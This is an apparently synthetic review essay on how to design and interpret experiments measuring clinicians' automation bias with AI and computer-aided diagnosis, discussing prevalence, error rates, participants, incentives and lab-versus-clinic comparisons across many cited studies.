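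Research on automation bias needs to establish whether wrong advice does more harm when targets are rare, and not only whether people miss more of them. *Worse in real life* (Drew, Guthrie and Reback, 2020) tested this with an artificial search task. According to AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography*, 30 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes, with and without software that marked likely targets. Targets appeared in half of the images in some blocks and in 10% in others. Students were more likely to miss a target that the software had left unmarked, and this effect was larger when targets were rare. In a second experiment, 31 new students saw the software's finding only after selecting a place in the image. The software's misses then had no effect on their performance.

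In experiments that Kunar and colleagues ran with real mammogram images and non-clinicians, wrong prompts increased missed cancers, but there was no prevalence effect when participants searched for a range of masses with the software's help. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found fewer misses and no increase in false alarms when people searched first and saw the software's marks afterwards.

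This evidence suggests that a set of cases in which disease is more common than in practice will understate omission errors, at least for software that shows its marks immediately. It may overstate commission errors, because people who rarely see disease are slower to accept that a doubtful mark is real. Neither conclusion has much support from studies of clinicians using current AI.

### When errors are rare

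Research on complacency suggests that clinicians check software less when it is rarely wrong. *The digital scalpel*, an article on AI in surgery, summarises work from aviation, nuclear power and process control in which operators who trusted a system became worse at detecting its errors. Participants in an experiment with a 30% error rate have more frequent reasons to stay alert than clinicians using software that is wrong in 2% of cases.

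Medical reader studies rarely vary the error rate deliberately. *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments* (Zheng and colleagues, 2001) did, but it is now 25 years old. Seven radiologists read mammograms from 120 cases five times, once without software marks and four times with them. The software marked either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities and placed either 0.5 or 2.0 false marks per image. The radiologists performed better with the most accurate marks than with none, and their performance fell as the marks became less accurate.

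With the poorer versions, radiologists also missed more abnormalities in unmarked areas. They should have missed fewer if unreliable software simply made people more watchful. However, the comparison is not quite equivalent, because software that marks only half of the abnormalities leaves many unmarked that the better version would have marked. Radiologists may also have spent their attention on dismissing false marks.

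A simulation gives a rough idea of how strongly reliance might depend on accuracy. In *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (2026), which calibrated its model to data on human reliance, acceptance of AI recommendations rose by about 8 percentage points as the AI's accuracy rose from 50% to 90%. Extending that slope from 70% to 98% accuracy would raise the invented 40% acceptance of wrong recommendations in the transfer example to about 46%. That would mean 9 wrong decisions per 1,000 cases instead of 8, compared with 14 if acceptance rose to 70%. This suggests that 70% is a pessimistic assumption rather than a likely one, but the relationship is modelled, covers acceptance of all recommendations rather than wrong ones alone, and was simulated only up to 90% accuracy.

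Errors that clinicians notice can also reduce their trust in the software. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 scoping review, found 13 studies that analysed correct and incorrect advice separately. Incorrect advice often lowered diagnostic performance, but there was also evidence that it lowered users' trust in the software and their confidence in their decisions. A participant who has caught three errors may therefore check the next output more carefully than a clinician who has seen none for a month.

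Clinicians may have little tolerance for such errors. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* describes an informal poll of staff in a hospital radiology department on how often a reader could acceptably be wrong about osteoarthritis of the knee. The 44 answers averaged 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI. The respondents included secretaries and administrators, so the figures are only indicative, but the error rate of an experimental AI that is wrong a quarter of the time would far exceed both.

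*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) may show some of this wariness. Second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion when it came from an AI than from a person, with about twice the odds of a correct final decision. The AI had lower specificity than the human first readers, so second readers may have come to expect false alarms from it. Alternatively, its mistakes may have been easier to recognise.

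A researcher who cannot include enough cases to study a 2% error rate can still test whether the rate matters by randomising clinicians to two higher rates and including the same wrong outputs in both groups. With five wrong outputs each, clinicians would read 50 cases at a 10% error rate and about 17 at 30%. Detecting a rise from 40% to 55% (invented rates) in the share of wrong outputs that clinicians follow, with 80% power and the same design effect of 1.4, would require about 48 clinicians in each group. The result would not show what happens at 2%, but a large difference would be a clear reason not to simply scale the findings to that rate.

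### Errors that real systems make

Researchers who invent the AI's errors can choose which cases it gets wrong. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, gave six radiologists 90 chest X-rays with sham AI results. The researchers made eight of these results false positives and four false negatives. Invented errors may occur on different cases from a real AI's errors, or look different.

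Real AI systems often fail on the cases that people find hard. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a 2025 study of Barrett's oesophagus, found that examiners who wrongly changed their decisions because of the AI had been less confident about those cases. The AI's assessment of those cases was often unstable too. If an experimenter assigns errors to cases at random, many will fall on easy cases, where clinicians can more readily reject them. The experiment would then understate how often clinicians follow a real system's errors.

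Some of these errors would happen without any advice, as they did in the electrocardiogram studies. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* measured how many by letting the AI run unseen during the unassisted consultations. When physicians could see the AI's suggestion, it was wrong in 51 of 140 consultations, and the physician made the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of those 51 (57%). When physicians could not see it, it was wrong in 47 of 120 consultations, and the physician made the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of those 47 (40%). The difference of about 16 points was not statistically significant, but with about 50 wrong suggestions in each condition, the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

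Real false positives usually have a cause that a radiologist can see. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* traces one system's false positives to shadows of the nipple and shoulder blade and to blood vessels seen end-on. The false positives in the brain aneurysm experiment described earlier, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, included a funnel-shaped widening at the start of an artery and an artery that splits and rejoins. Both can look like an aneurysm. A radiologist has much less reason to agree with a mark that a researcher has placed on ordinary tissue.

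Obvious errors may also affect later cases. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two experiments in which people thought a model was less accurate if it failed on an easy task than if it failed on a hard one. One absurd output early in a session could therefore make participants suspicious of the plausible errors that follow.

If researchers know how common each kind of error is in practice, they can correct for an unrealistic mixture in the experiment. Suppose an experiment contains equal numbers of obvious and plausible errors, and clinicians follow 20% of the obvious ones and 60% of the plausible ones. The simple average is 40%. If nine in ten of the system's errors in practice are plausible, the weighted average is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20%, or 56%. This method needs only a log of the system's past errors and enough examples of each kind in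 the experiment.

Real errors also tend to cluster. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* used the output of a real system, which disagreed with the reference standard in 12% of cases. Readers followed 70% of its false negatives. The paper reports that they followed 76% of its false positives and did not follow 30%, which cannot both be right. The errors that readers followed mostly concerned a few findings, such as an imbalance between the two ventricles of the heart. A clinician who uses such a system for months could learn to double-check the ventricles, but participants in an experiment with randomly scattered errors have no such pattern to learn. Clustering can also be more dangerous if the errors fall mainly on one group of patients whom a particular clinic rarely sees.

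Using a real system's errors requires an answer key reliable enough to identify them. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) scored the same answers from 51 participants against an image set's original labels and against an independent standard from radiologists. Under the original labels, participants seemed to have accepted both false alarms and missed disease from the AI. Under the radiologists' standard, the remaining cases of over-reliance all involved missed disease, because the AI had raised no false alarms on those images.

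Researchers studying language models also have to choose how to present a wrong diagnosis, because these models can argue for their answers. A fluent argument might persuade a doctor who would have questioned a bare label, or it might expose the error by citing a finding that the patient doesn't have. Researchers could separate these effects by showing the same wrong diagnosis to different participants as a label, as a label with a probability, and as a paragraph of reasoning. In *The message matters*, even rewording a yes-or-no recommendation changed how well people detected cancers in searches where cancers were rare.

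### Early correct advice and what participants are told

Many experiments try to create some of the trust that clinicians would have in familiar software. Dratsch and colleagues showed participants ten correct suggestions before the 40 that included 12 errors, and Lyell and colleagues showed them a video in which the drug alerts worked correctly.

Ten correct suggestions in a row are weak evidence that a system is accurate, because a system that is wrong 26% of the time has about a 5% chance of producing them. To rule out an error rate above 2% with the same confidence, a user would need to see about 150 correct suggestions in a row. People do not calculate this, and some will trust a system after three correct answers.

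An experiment that opens with a run of correct advice and then introduces frequent errors simulates a system that has become unreliable, as a product might after a faulty update. That is a realistic danger and a good reason to run such an experiment, but the results may not apply to software that has always been wrong in 2% of cases.

Researchers can learn more from the same data by reporting responses to the first wrong output separately from responses to later ones. At that point no participant has noticed an error by the system, which is also true of many clinicians on an ordinary day. Each clinician supplies only one such judgement, so the design effect is 1, but estimating a 20% rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 61 clinicians rather than 18. The first error should also occur in different cases for different participants, or the result will describe only one case.

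Equivalent statements about an AI's accuracy can affect people's behaviour differently. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), participants classified samples by their proportions of dark and light cells, with help from an AI. When the AI's advice was wrong, participants in the first phase made errors 13% of the time if they had read that the AI was 20% wrong, 20% of the time if they had read that it was 80% correct, and 29% of the time if they had read nothing about its accuracy. What participants read made no apparent difference when the AI was right.

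Researchers who include extra AI errors must decide what to tell participants about the AI's accuracy. If they quote the product's accuracy in practice, the figure will be wrong for the cases in the experiment. If they disclose the extra errors, participants will probably look for them. Researchers can measure how the disclosure affects participants by randomly assigning them to read either the product's usual accuracy or its true accuracy in the experiment, and can explain the difference to everyone afterwards.

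## Choosing the participants and the working conditions

The same cases with the same wrong advice can give different results, depending on who judges the cases and under what conditions. The cheapest way to run an experiment is to recruit whoever is available, show them an image or a few lines of text, have them judge dozens of cases in one sitting and attach no consequences to their answers. Each shortcut probably changes how often participants follow wrong advice, but they don't all change it in the same direction, and researchers have tested few of them directly.

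### Who takes part

Clinicians' time is expensive, so many experiments on AI advice use students or online crowdworkers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed 41 papers on AI systems that explain their output. Only 12 tested the system with the kind of expert who would use it.

Automation bias was weaker when experts worked on tasks from their own jobs. Five of the studies that found the bias used online workers and asked them questions in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with relevant training, such as medical students, on a task outside their job. The three that tested experts on a realistic version of their own task found much weaker evidence of the bias. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on their own tasks.

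The pattern is suggestive, but Ziadeh and Knoche compared the studies' conclusions, not the size of their effects. They also report nine studies with automation bias but describe ten. Some of the studies were not clinical, and one of the four that found no bias involved specialists who test software for ease of use. Most of the studies that found the bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging a present condition and gives them more reason to rely on the software.

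An experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* shows that lay people will follow wrong advice on a task they can do well unaided. The researchers recruited 243 people online and asked them to imagine being clinicians diagnosing an invented disease from the proportions of dark and light cells in pictures of tissue. The simulated AI was always wrong about pictures in which 60% of the cells were dark. People working without the AI misclassified 4% of these pictures, while those with it misclassified 35%, or 32% if they had read a general warning that AI can make mistakes.

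Because the disease was invented, everyone began with the same knowledge, which makes the experiment a good test of whether wrong advice causes errors. But the participants had learned the rule only minutes earlier and had no experience to check the AI's advice against. After the researchers switched the AI off, people who had used it without a warning still misclassified 24% of such pictures, compared with 6% in the group that had never used it. A pathologist with years of practice would presumably be harder to mislead in a quarter of an hour, so the 35% is a poor guide to how often pathologists follow wrong advice.

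Specialists can respond to AI advice very differently from other participants. Choudhury and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists classified images with AI advice. The dermatologists relied more on correct than on incorrect advice, but they relied little on the advice overall and mainly trusted their own judgement. In Choudhury and colleagues' own experiment, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations. Most of those participants were nurses judging diagnoses, and the researchers had recruited them through a commercial survey panel without checking their credentials.

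The two studies had different participants, tasks and advice, so comparing them cannot show how much of the difference in reliance comes from expertise. Low reliance among dermatologists also may not extend to other doctors, because doctors who are rarely wrong have better grounds for ignoring the software. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) puts diagnostic error rates at 1–2% in visual specialties such as dermatology and radiology, and at around 15% in many other areas of medicine.

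Comparisons within a single experiment are stronger evidence, because everyone judges the same cases. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, more experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better, and in Rosbach and colleagues' pathology experiment, more experienced experts relied less on the AI. In an exploratory analysis by Choudhury and colleagues, trust ratings differed more between correct and wrong recommendations among participants with more than ten years' experience. There is therefore fairly good evidence that using junior participants inflates an estimate of automation bias meant for senior clinicians. The evidence is weaker for lay participants. A direct test would have to give lay people and clinicians the same cases and the same wrong advice.

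Junior participants are a suitable sample if junior staff will use the software. Lyell and colleagues tested final-year medical students, who were close to becoming the doctors who prescribe for newly admitted patients. A researcher who needs a large sample could test, for example, 200 students and 30 consultants on the same cases. If the two groups differed widely, the students' results would not support a claim about consultants.

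Volunteers may also be keener on AI than their colleagues. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, trust ratings were 0.39 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of intention to use AI. A two-point difference on that scale would therefore correspond to a difference in trust of about 0.78, roughly the average gap in trust between correct and wrong recommendations. This is only a reason for concern, because researchers cannot tell from trust ratings alone who accepts wrong advice. They could check whether volunteers are keener by asking all the staff of a department the same question and comparing the volunteers' answers with everyone else's.

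### What participants know about the patient

Clinicians object to cases that consist only of an image. In *Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research*, Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues (2025) set out to compare two interfaces for DoctOral-AI, a prototype that classifies lesions in the mouth as cancer, ulcers or injuries. They designed it for remote areas and humanitarian missions with few specialists. Besides classifying the lesion, it draws a box around it, highlights the pixels that most influenced the classification, and plots the case next to similar ones from its training data.

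Ten dental specialists took part, three with less than two years' experience, four with five to ten years and three with more than 15. With no patient history, they looked at lesion images that expert pathologists had already classified, and gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. One interface displayed all the AI's information at once. The other revealed it in stages, which was supposed to make users think harder and rely on the AI less.

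Reliance on the AI, measured by weight of advice, rose slightly from 0.10 with the first interface to 0.14 with the second. The increase was mostly among less experienced participants, who were also less accurate and benefited more from the AI's suggestions. One participant said the staged version "seems to have a machine that thinks", so the delay may have made the AI look more careful.

A rise of 0.04 among ten people is too small to support a conclusion, since one person whose weight rose by 0.4 could account for all of it. Turchi and colleagues also do not explain how they calculated a weight of advice, which normally requires numerical estimates, for a choice among three diagnoses. If the figures are comparable with those from other experiments, both are well below the usual 0.3. The participants hardly deferred to the AI, even in an experiment they found unrealistic.

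Turchi and colleagues regard the interviews as the more useful result. A senior clinician told them, "We don't actually work this way," and listed braces, smoking and age among the factors that help explain a lesion. Participants expected to use such a tool mainly for complex or ambiguous cases, rather than for one case after another. Experienced clinicians said that the AI sometimes drew their attention to features they would not normally prioritise. Participants also cared about how confident they were and what harm a mistake might do, neither of which is measured by an accuracy score.

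Turchi and colleagues propose showing the patient's age, smoking history, dental appliances, medicines and earlier lesions beside the image, even if the AI uses only the image. They would also let clinicians choose when to consult the AI, follow its use over a longer period, and work with clinicians to define measures that take account of uncertainty and harm. These proposals are sensible, but they rest on a small study and on what ten people said about their work. The researchers did not repeat the test with patient histories, so they could not show whether the histories would have changed anyone's reliance on the AI.

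Leaving out the history probably makes people follow wrong advice more often, because it removes grounds for rejecting it. If the AI calls a sore cancer, a dentist who can see a broken tooth rubbing against it has a reason to disagree. The effect would depend on the case, though. If a heavy smoker has a harmless ulcer and the AI calls it cancer, the history makes the wrong advice more convincing.

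Cases that present a patient at a single moment, as in the respiratory survey, also do not show whether the patient is improving. Sokol and colleagues imagine two patients with identical measurements at one moment, one recovering and the other getting worse. A model using only those measurements makes the same prediction for both. A clinician who had followed both patients could tell that one prediction was wrong, but a participant who sees only the measurements cannot.

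An experiment on hospital discharge gives some idea of how much it can matter to leave the patient out of a study. Cox, Leeds and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of patients’ hospital discharge preferences on uptake of clinical decision support*, asked 38 medical students to decide when to send eight surgical patients home. The students read real, anonymized hospital records and examined people trained to play the patients. Each "standardized patient" acted eager to go home in some sessions and reluctant in others, while the record stayed the same. Half of the students also had software that estimated the risk of readmission within 30 days and recommended discharge when that risk was low enough.

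The table shows how often the students' decisions matched a recommendation to discharge. Students without the software did not see the recommendation, so their figures indicate how often students would choose discharge without it.

| | Reluctant patient | Eager patient |
|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 25% | 51% |
| With the software | 38% | 58% |

The patient's attitude changed the rate of agreement by 20 to 26 percentage points, and the software changed it by 7 to 12. Students also kept reluctant patients about two days longer than eager ones, while the software shortened the stay by about one day. A written case with no patient to talk to would have left out the larger influence, so less besides the software would have affected the students' decisions.

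However, Cox and colleagues did not plant any wrong advice, so their experiment does not measure automation bias. It shows that contact with a patient competes with software for influence over a decision, which could be good or bad. A patient eager to go home might well persuade a doctor to accept a wrong recommendation to discharge them.

### How cases arrive

Most experiments give advice on every case, whereas the dental specialists said they would ask for it mainly on difficult ones. Giving advice only on difficult cases raises the rate of automation bias but lowers the number of wrong decisions it causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 cases are easy and 20 are hard, that the AI is wrong on 10% of each, and that doctors follow 10% of the wrong advice on easy cases and 50% on hard ones. With advice on every case, doctors follow an average of 1.8 of the 10 wrong recommendations,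 or 18%. With advice only on hard cases, they follow an average of 1 of the 2 wrong recommendations, or 50%.

| | Advice on every case | Advice on hard cases only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs seen | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong outputs followed | 1.8 | 1 |
| Share followed | 18% | 50% |

An experiment that gives advice on every case would therefore understate how often these doctors follow wrong advice they ask for, and overstate how many wrong decisions result. For a drug alert that appears automatically, giving advice on every relevant case is realistic. For a chatbot, it is better to let participants decide when to ask for advice, as the researchers did in the Lahore trial of language-model advice, and to record which cases they ask about.

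There is only weak evidence that experiments underestimate automation bias when they give participants a quiet room and plenty of time, although these conditions should make checking easier. A ten-second countdown did not make negative consultations more frequent among Rosbach and colleagues' pathologists, and interruptions had no detectable effect on Lyell and colleagues' students. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, participants with 45 seconds per case accepted 189 of 374 wrong recommendations, and those with no limit accepted 185 of 374. The two groups read different cases, so a difference in difficulty could have hidden an effect of the time limit.

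### Long runs of cases

Participants may tire during a long session and start accepting whatever the AI suggests. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023), Zhang, Tong and colleagues listed seven earlier papers whose participants had worked through 20 to 50 tasks. They tested whether such long series might cause the over-reliance researchers were finding.

In their own non-medical task, 47 lay participants read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from five options, with a prediction from a real but simple model above the text. The researchers divided the biographies into ten blocks of five, with exactly one wrong prediction in each block, and randomised the order. This let them measure over-reliance in each block as the share of participants who agreed with the wrong prediction. Some participants did all 50 tasks in one session, while others received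 one block at a time on their phones, at least an hour apart. Some participants in each group also saw highlighted words that explained the prediction.

The table shows the share of participants who agreed with the wrong prediction at the beginning and end of the series, calculated from Zhang and colleagues' published regression.

| Group | First block | Tenth block |
|---|---|---|
| One session, no explanations | 47% | 60% |
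| One session, explanations | 47% | 60% |
| Short sessions, no explanations | 56% | 51% |
| Short sessions, explanations | 58% | 71% |

Over-reliance rose by about 13 percentage points in three of the four groups and fell slightly in the other, though that fall is hard to interpret with so few people. Participants also spent less and less time on each task. Splitting the series into shorter sessions, which should have helped if long sessions were the cause, gave no clear reduction in over-reliance. In the regression, the groups with short sessions were on average more over-reliant, although a comparison of participants' overall rates showed no significant difference. Nobody worked without the AI, so some of the wrong answers may not reflect over-reliance.

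Zhang and colleagues point out that people may come to trust an AI more as they use it, no matter how researchers schedule the tasks. They had hoped that the short sessions would separate this explanation from fatigue, but participants complained about the number of sessions, which may have been as tiresome as one long one. They conclude that the cause remains unclear. Turchi and colleagues nevertheless cite the paper to support the view that experimental design may cause over-reliance. Zhang and colleagues' abstract does report "indications" of this, but their results do not show that study design causes over-reliance.

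The 2026 experiments with the invented tissue disease give another reason to doubt that fatigue is the whole explanation. In the first experiment, students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy made more errors on the wrongly labelled pictures in the second half of the assisted phase than in the first half. Students who had read its accuracy or error rate classified just as many pictures, but their errors did not increase. In the third experiment, however, errors increased both with and without a general warning, as *Warning people about the risk of AI error* also reports.

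Feedback may reverse the trend. Choudhury and colleagues told participants after each case whether the recommendation had been right. The recommendations were wrong slightly more than half the time. Over 21 cases, trust fell by about 1.1 points on the seven-point scale in one set of cases and stayed roughly level in the other. Clinicians rarely learn so quickly whether software was right, so immediate feedback probably makes participants more cautious than they would be at work.

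A long series of cases can be realistic for a radiologist, who may read screening mammograms one after another for hours, but a general practitioner might see an AI's suggestion only a few times a day. A session of 50 cases may therefore overstate automation bias in general practitioners, though the evidence for this is weak and comes from lay people. The block design is worth copying in either case. If researchers spread the wrong outputs evenly through the session and vary which ones come early, they can report how behaviour changes during the session without needing more participants.

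### Rewards for being right

Nobody is harmed when a participant follows wrong advice in an experiment, so participants may check less than they would for a real patient. Some researchers offer rewards to make up for this. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone a €10 voucher and the most accurate participants a chance of another €5. Choudhury and colleagues added ten points for accepting correct advice or rejecting wrong advice, and deducted ten for the opposite. Participants in both experiments still agreed with about half of the wrong outputs or more, so modest rewards do not eliminate this behaviour. Neither experiment had a comparison group without the reward, so it is unclear whether the rewards reduced it.

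Cox and colleagues came closer to a clinical incentive by paying students $15 for each discharged patient who was not readmitted, up to $120. They did not vary the payment either, and it was difficult to design well because the patient records could not show what would have happened if a patient had gone home on a different day. The researchers therefore decided readmissions by a random draw, using the probability their statistical model gave for the day the student chose.

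The same model produced the software's recommendations, so the software's risk estimates were correct by construction and could not mislead a student who relied on them. A similar experiment on automation bias would need outcomes that do not depend on the software, such as the earliest safe day as judged by a panel of specialists.

The payment also encouraged students to be cautious. A student who kept a patient in hospital lost only time, whereas a real hospital loses the use of a bed. This may partly explain why students with the software followed fewer than half of its recommendations to discharge. The financial incentive was small, though. If another day in hospital reduced the risk of readmission from 15% to 13% (invented figures), waiting would be worth 30 cents to the student on average.

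A reward that counts every mistake equally can even create apparent automation bias. Someone who wants to minimise the expected cost of errors should call a case abnormal when the probability of disease exceeds

*C*<sub>F</sub> / (*C*<sub>F</sub> + *C*<sub>M</sub>),

where *C*<sub>F</sub> is the cost of a false alarm and *C*<sub>M</sub> is the cost of a missed disease. With equal costs, the threshold is 50%. If a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as a false alarm (an invented ratio), the threshold is about 5%. Now suppose that a radiologist sees a 10% chance of cancer in a mammogram that the software has left unmarked. At work, the radiologist would recall the woman. In an experiment that deducts one point for any mistake, the radiologist does better to call the mammogram normal. If there is a cancer, the researchers will record an omission error, even though the radiologist noticed the suspicious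 area and did not defer to the software.

Lay participants may treat misses and false alarms alike even without such a reward. The second and third tissue experiments found no reliable difference between an AI that missed the disease and one that raised false alarms. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* suggests that non-experts may not have weighed the two errors as physicians do. Researchers who pay for accuracy could ask clinicians how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss, and set the penalties accordingly.

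### Blame, records and being watched

Paying participants is a weak substitute for making them responsible for their decisions. A clinician who follows wrong advice at work may have to explain the decision to a patient, a manager or a court, which should encourage clinicians to check advice. But they can also be blamed for overruling it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* suggests that people may follow an AI against their own judgement because they fear being held accountable for contradicting it. An anonymous experiment removes both pressures, so nobody can predict by reasoning alone whether it will overstate or understate automation bias.

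Fear of blame probably has the most effect on how radiologists respond to false alarms. If the software marks a shadow on a chest X-ray and the radiologist dismisses it, a lawyer could later point to the mark. Ordering another scan is legally safer for the radiologist, even when the shadow is almost certainly harmless. A radiologist who orders the scan for this reason makes a commission error that has little to do with trusting the software, and more training in how AI fails would not prevent it.

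To test this, researchers can keep the cases and the advice the same and change only what participants believe will happen to the AI's result. Bernstein and colleagues did this in their chest X-ray experiment with sham AI results. The radiologists made slightly more false-positive errors when they believed the results would be kept than when they believed the results would be deleted. The difference was small compared with the effect of the wrong results, and six radiologists are too few to establish its size. The finding suggests that researchers should tell participants whether to assume that the AI's output will stay on the patient's record, and should report what they told them.

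Participants are probably more careful when they know someone is watching, which would make experiments underestimate automation bias. Evans and colleagues' comparison of radiologists at work and in the laboratory cannot isolate this effect, because the prevalence of cancer also differed between the two settings. The discharge experiment took place in rooms that the medical school normally used for practical examinations with standardized patients, so its students may have behaved as though someone were grading them. People who answer an online survey at home are observed less, but researchers know less about how much attention these participants are paying.

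Participants may also work out what the researchers want to know. Telling them after every case whether the AI was right makes it obvious that the test is about catching its mistakes. Lyell and colleagues avoided this by telling participants that the software was still under development, which gave a believable reason for the occasional wrong alert. Researchers who conceal the purpose this way need to explain it afterwards, but first they can ask participants what they thought the study was about and report separately on those who guessed correctly. A difference between the groups would be a warning sign, but it would not measure the effect of suspicion, because participants who guessed may have been more attentive from the start.

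## Checking laboratory results against clinical practice

The most direct way to find out whether a test distorts behaviour is to compare how the same clinicians judge the same cases at work and in the test. Breast screening suits this comparison because clinics store both the images and the radiologists' original decisions. But researchers who have made this comparison were studying accuracy in general, so evidence about wrong advice in practice has to come from other sources, mainly patient records.

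### The same readers in the clinic and in a test

Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, had nine experienced radiologists reread screening mammograms that they had originally read in the clinic, mixed with others that none had seen before. Both sets were enriched. The researchers compared the radiologists' laboratory decisions about which women to recall with the original clinical decisions. On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic and differed less from one another there.

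Soh and colleagues obtained a more reassuring result with ten Australian readers of screening mammograms, each of whom reread 200 of their own past cases. Five did this twice, at least four months apart, once in their usual clinic and once in a laboratory with the same kind of workstation, and could see the women's earlier mammograms both times. The other five worked in the laboratory without the earlier mammograms. To measure how much readers disagree with themselves, the researchers had five more readers judge one of the sets twice under identical laboratory conditions.

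The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's coefficient of concordance, *W*, which runs from 0 to 1. For two readings of the same cases, it is related to the ordinary rank correlation *r* by

*W* = (1 + *r*) / 2,

apart from small differences caused by tied ratings. Two unrelated readings would therefore score about 0.5, not 0. The last column below uses this formula to convert the published values.

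| Readings compared | *W* | Approximate rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original report and test in the reader's own clinic | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Original report and laboratory test | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Original report and laboratory test without earlier mammograms | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Two identical laboratory tests | 0.77 | 0.54 |

A correlation of 0.44 is not far below the 0.54 that experienced readers achieved when nothing changed between the two readings, so most of the disagreement between test and clinic was probably ordinary day-to-day variation. Moving the test from the clinic to a laboratory made almost no difference. Removing the earlier mammograms seems to have lowered agreement slightly, though different readers took part in that comparison. This gives researchers with limited budgets a reason to provide the information that readers normally have before paying for a realistic setting.

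Readers in Soh and colleagues' study tended to find more cancers in the test than in the clinic, although the rise in sensitivity was not statistically significant. Gur and colleagues' result would suggest the opposite. Soh and colleagues attribute the contrast with earlier work to extra information that readers in those studies had only in the clinic. Gur and colleagues' radiologists had used computer-aided detection, and radiologists in a study by Rutter and Taplin (2000) had used ultrasound and magnified views. Soh and colleagues kept the information the same in both settings, except for earlier mammograms, which they deliberately removed.

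The researchers' choice of cases may also have contributed. A full set contained 20 cancers, ten of which the reader had missed in the clinic, so clinical sensitivity was about 50% by design. The five additional readers found 70% of the cancers in one of these sets both times. If the original reader also had a 70% chance of finding each cancer on any given day, that reader would find about 14 of the 20 the next time, even if the test had no effect. The missed cancers were probably harder to find than the others, which would make the rise smaller. Retesting clinicians only on wrong advice they had once followed would create the same problem, because some of them would reject it the second time by chance.

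Neither study measured automation bias, because neither compared how readers responded to wrong advice in the clinic and in a test. Readers could be equally accurate in both settings and still follow wrong advice more often in one. The studies also give no reason to expect a constant difference between test and practice, even in accuracy. Gur and colleagues' radiologists did better at work than in the test, whereas those whom Evans and colleagues tested with hidden cancers did worse at work.

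### Whether a test can rank clinicians

A hospital might want to use a test to find the clinicians who most need help resisting wrong advice. The test would have to rank them in roughly the same order as their clinical work does, even if they all did worse on the test than at work. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance*, checked this for accuracy in mammography. They gave 83 American radiologists test sets of about 110 mammograms and compared the results with each radiologist's clinical record.

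Across all the sets, the rank correlation between test and clinical performance was 0.15 for sensitivity and 0.14 for specificity, and neither differed significantly from zero. The correlation seemed to depend on the composition of the set. It was close to zero for both measures in sets where 30 mammograms showed cancer. In sets with only 15 cancers, which were also harder to see, the correlation for sensitivity reached 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.69), measured against an expert panel's view of which women needed recalling. Nearly all readers find easy cancers, so these cannot distinguish good readers from weaker ones. Miglioretti and colleagues had no clear explanation for the effect of having fewer cancers.

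Low correlations can result from small samples, even if radiologists work identically in tests and in the clinic. The clinical records used to estimate sensitivity contained an average of only 26 cancers per radiologist. If a radiologist's true sensitivity is 87%, chance alone can easily move an estimate based on 26 cancers by 13 percentage points in either direction, and a test with 15 cancers is even less precise. An automation bias experiment with five wrong outputs per clinician has the same weakness. It may estimate the group average reasonably well, but a hospital cannot use it to identify its most susceptible doctors.

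### Wrong computer readings that physicians left uncorrected

Electrocardiogram machines usually suggest a diagnosis along with the tracing, and a physician is supposed to check it. Hospitals keep the tracings and the suggested diagnoses, so researchers can find suggestions that were wrong and see what the physicians did. Two such studies concern atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Patients with it often take anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding.

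In *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004) reinterpreted 2,298 hospital electrocardiograms that the computer had read as atrial fibrillation. In *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019) did the same for 988 patients at 31 primary care centres in southern Sweden. They also included atrial flutter, a related rhythm that doctors treat with the same anticoagulants.

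| | Bogun and colleagues | Lindow and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a wrong computer reading | 382 of 1,085 (35%) | 89 of 988 (9%) |
| Wrong readings that the physician did not correct | 92 of 382 (24%) | 36 of 77 (47%) |
| Patients who received inappropriate drugs | 39 | 12 on anticoagulants, 2 on other heart drugs |

In the Swedish study, the denominator for uncorrected readings is 77 because the records of the other 12 patients did not include the physician's interpretation.

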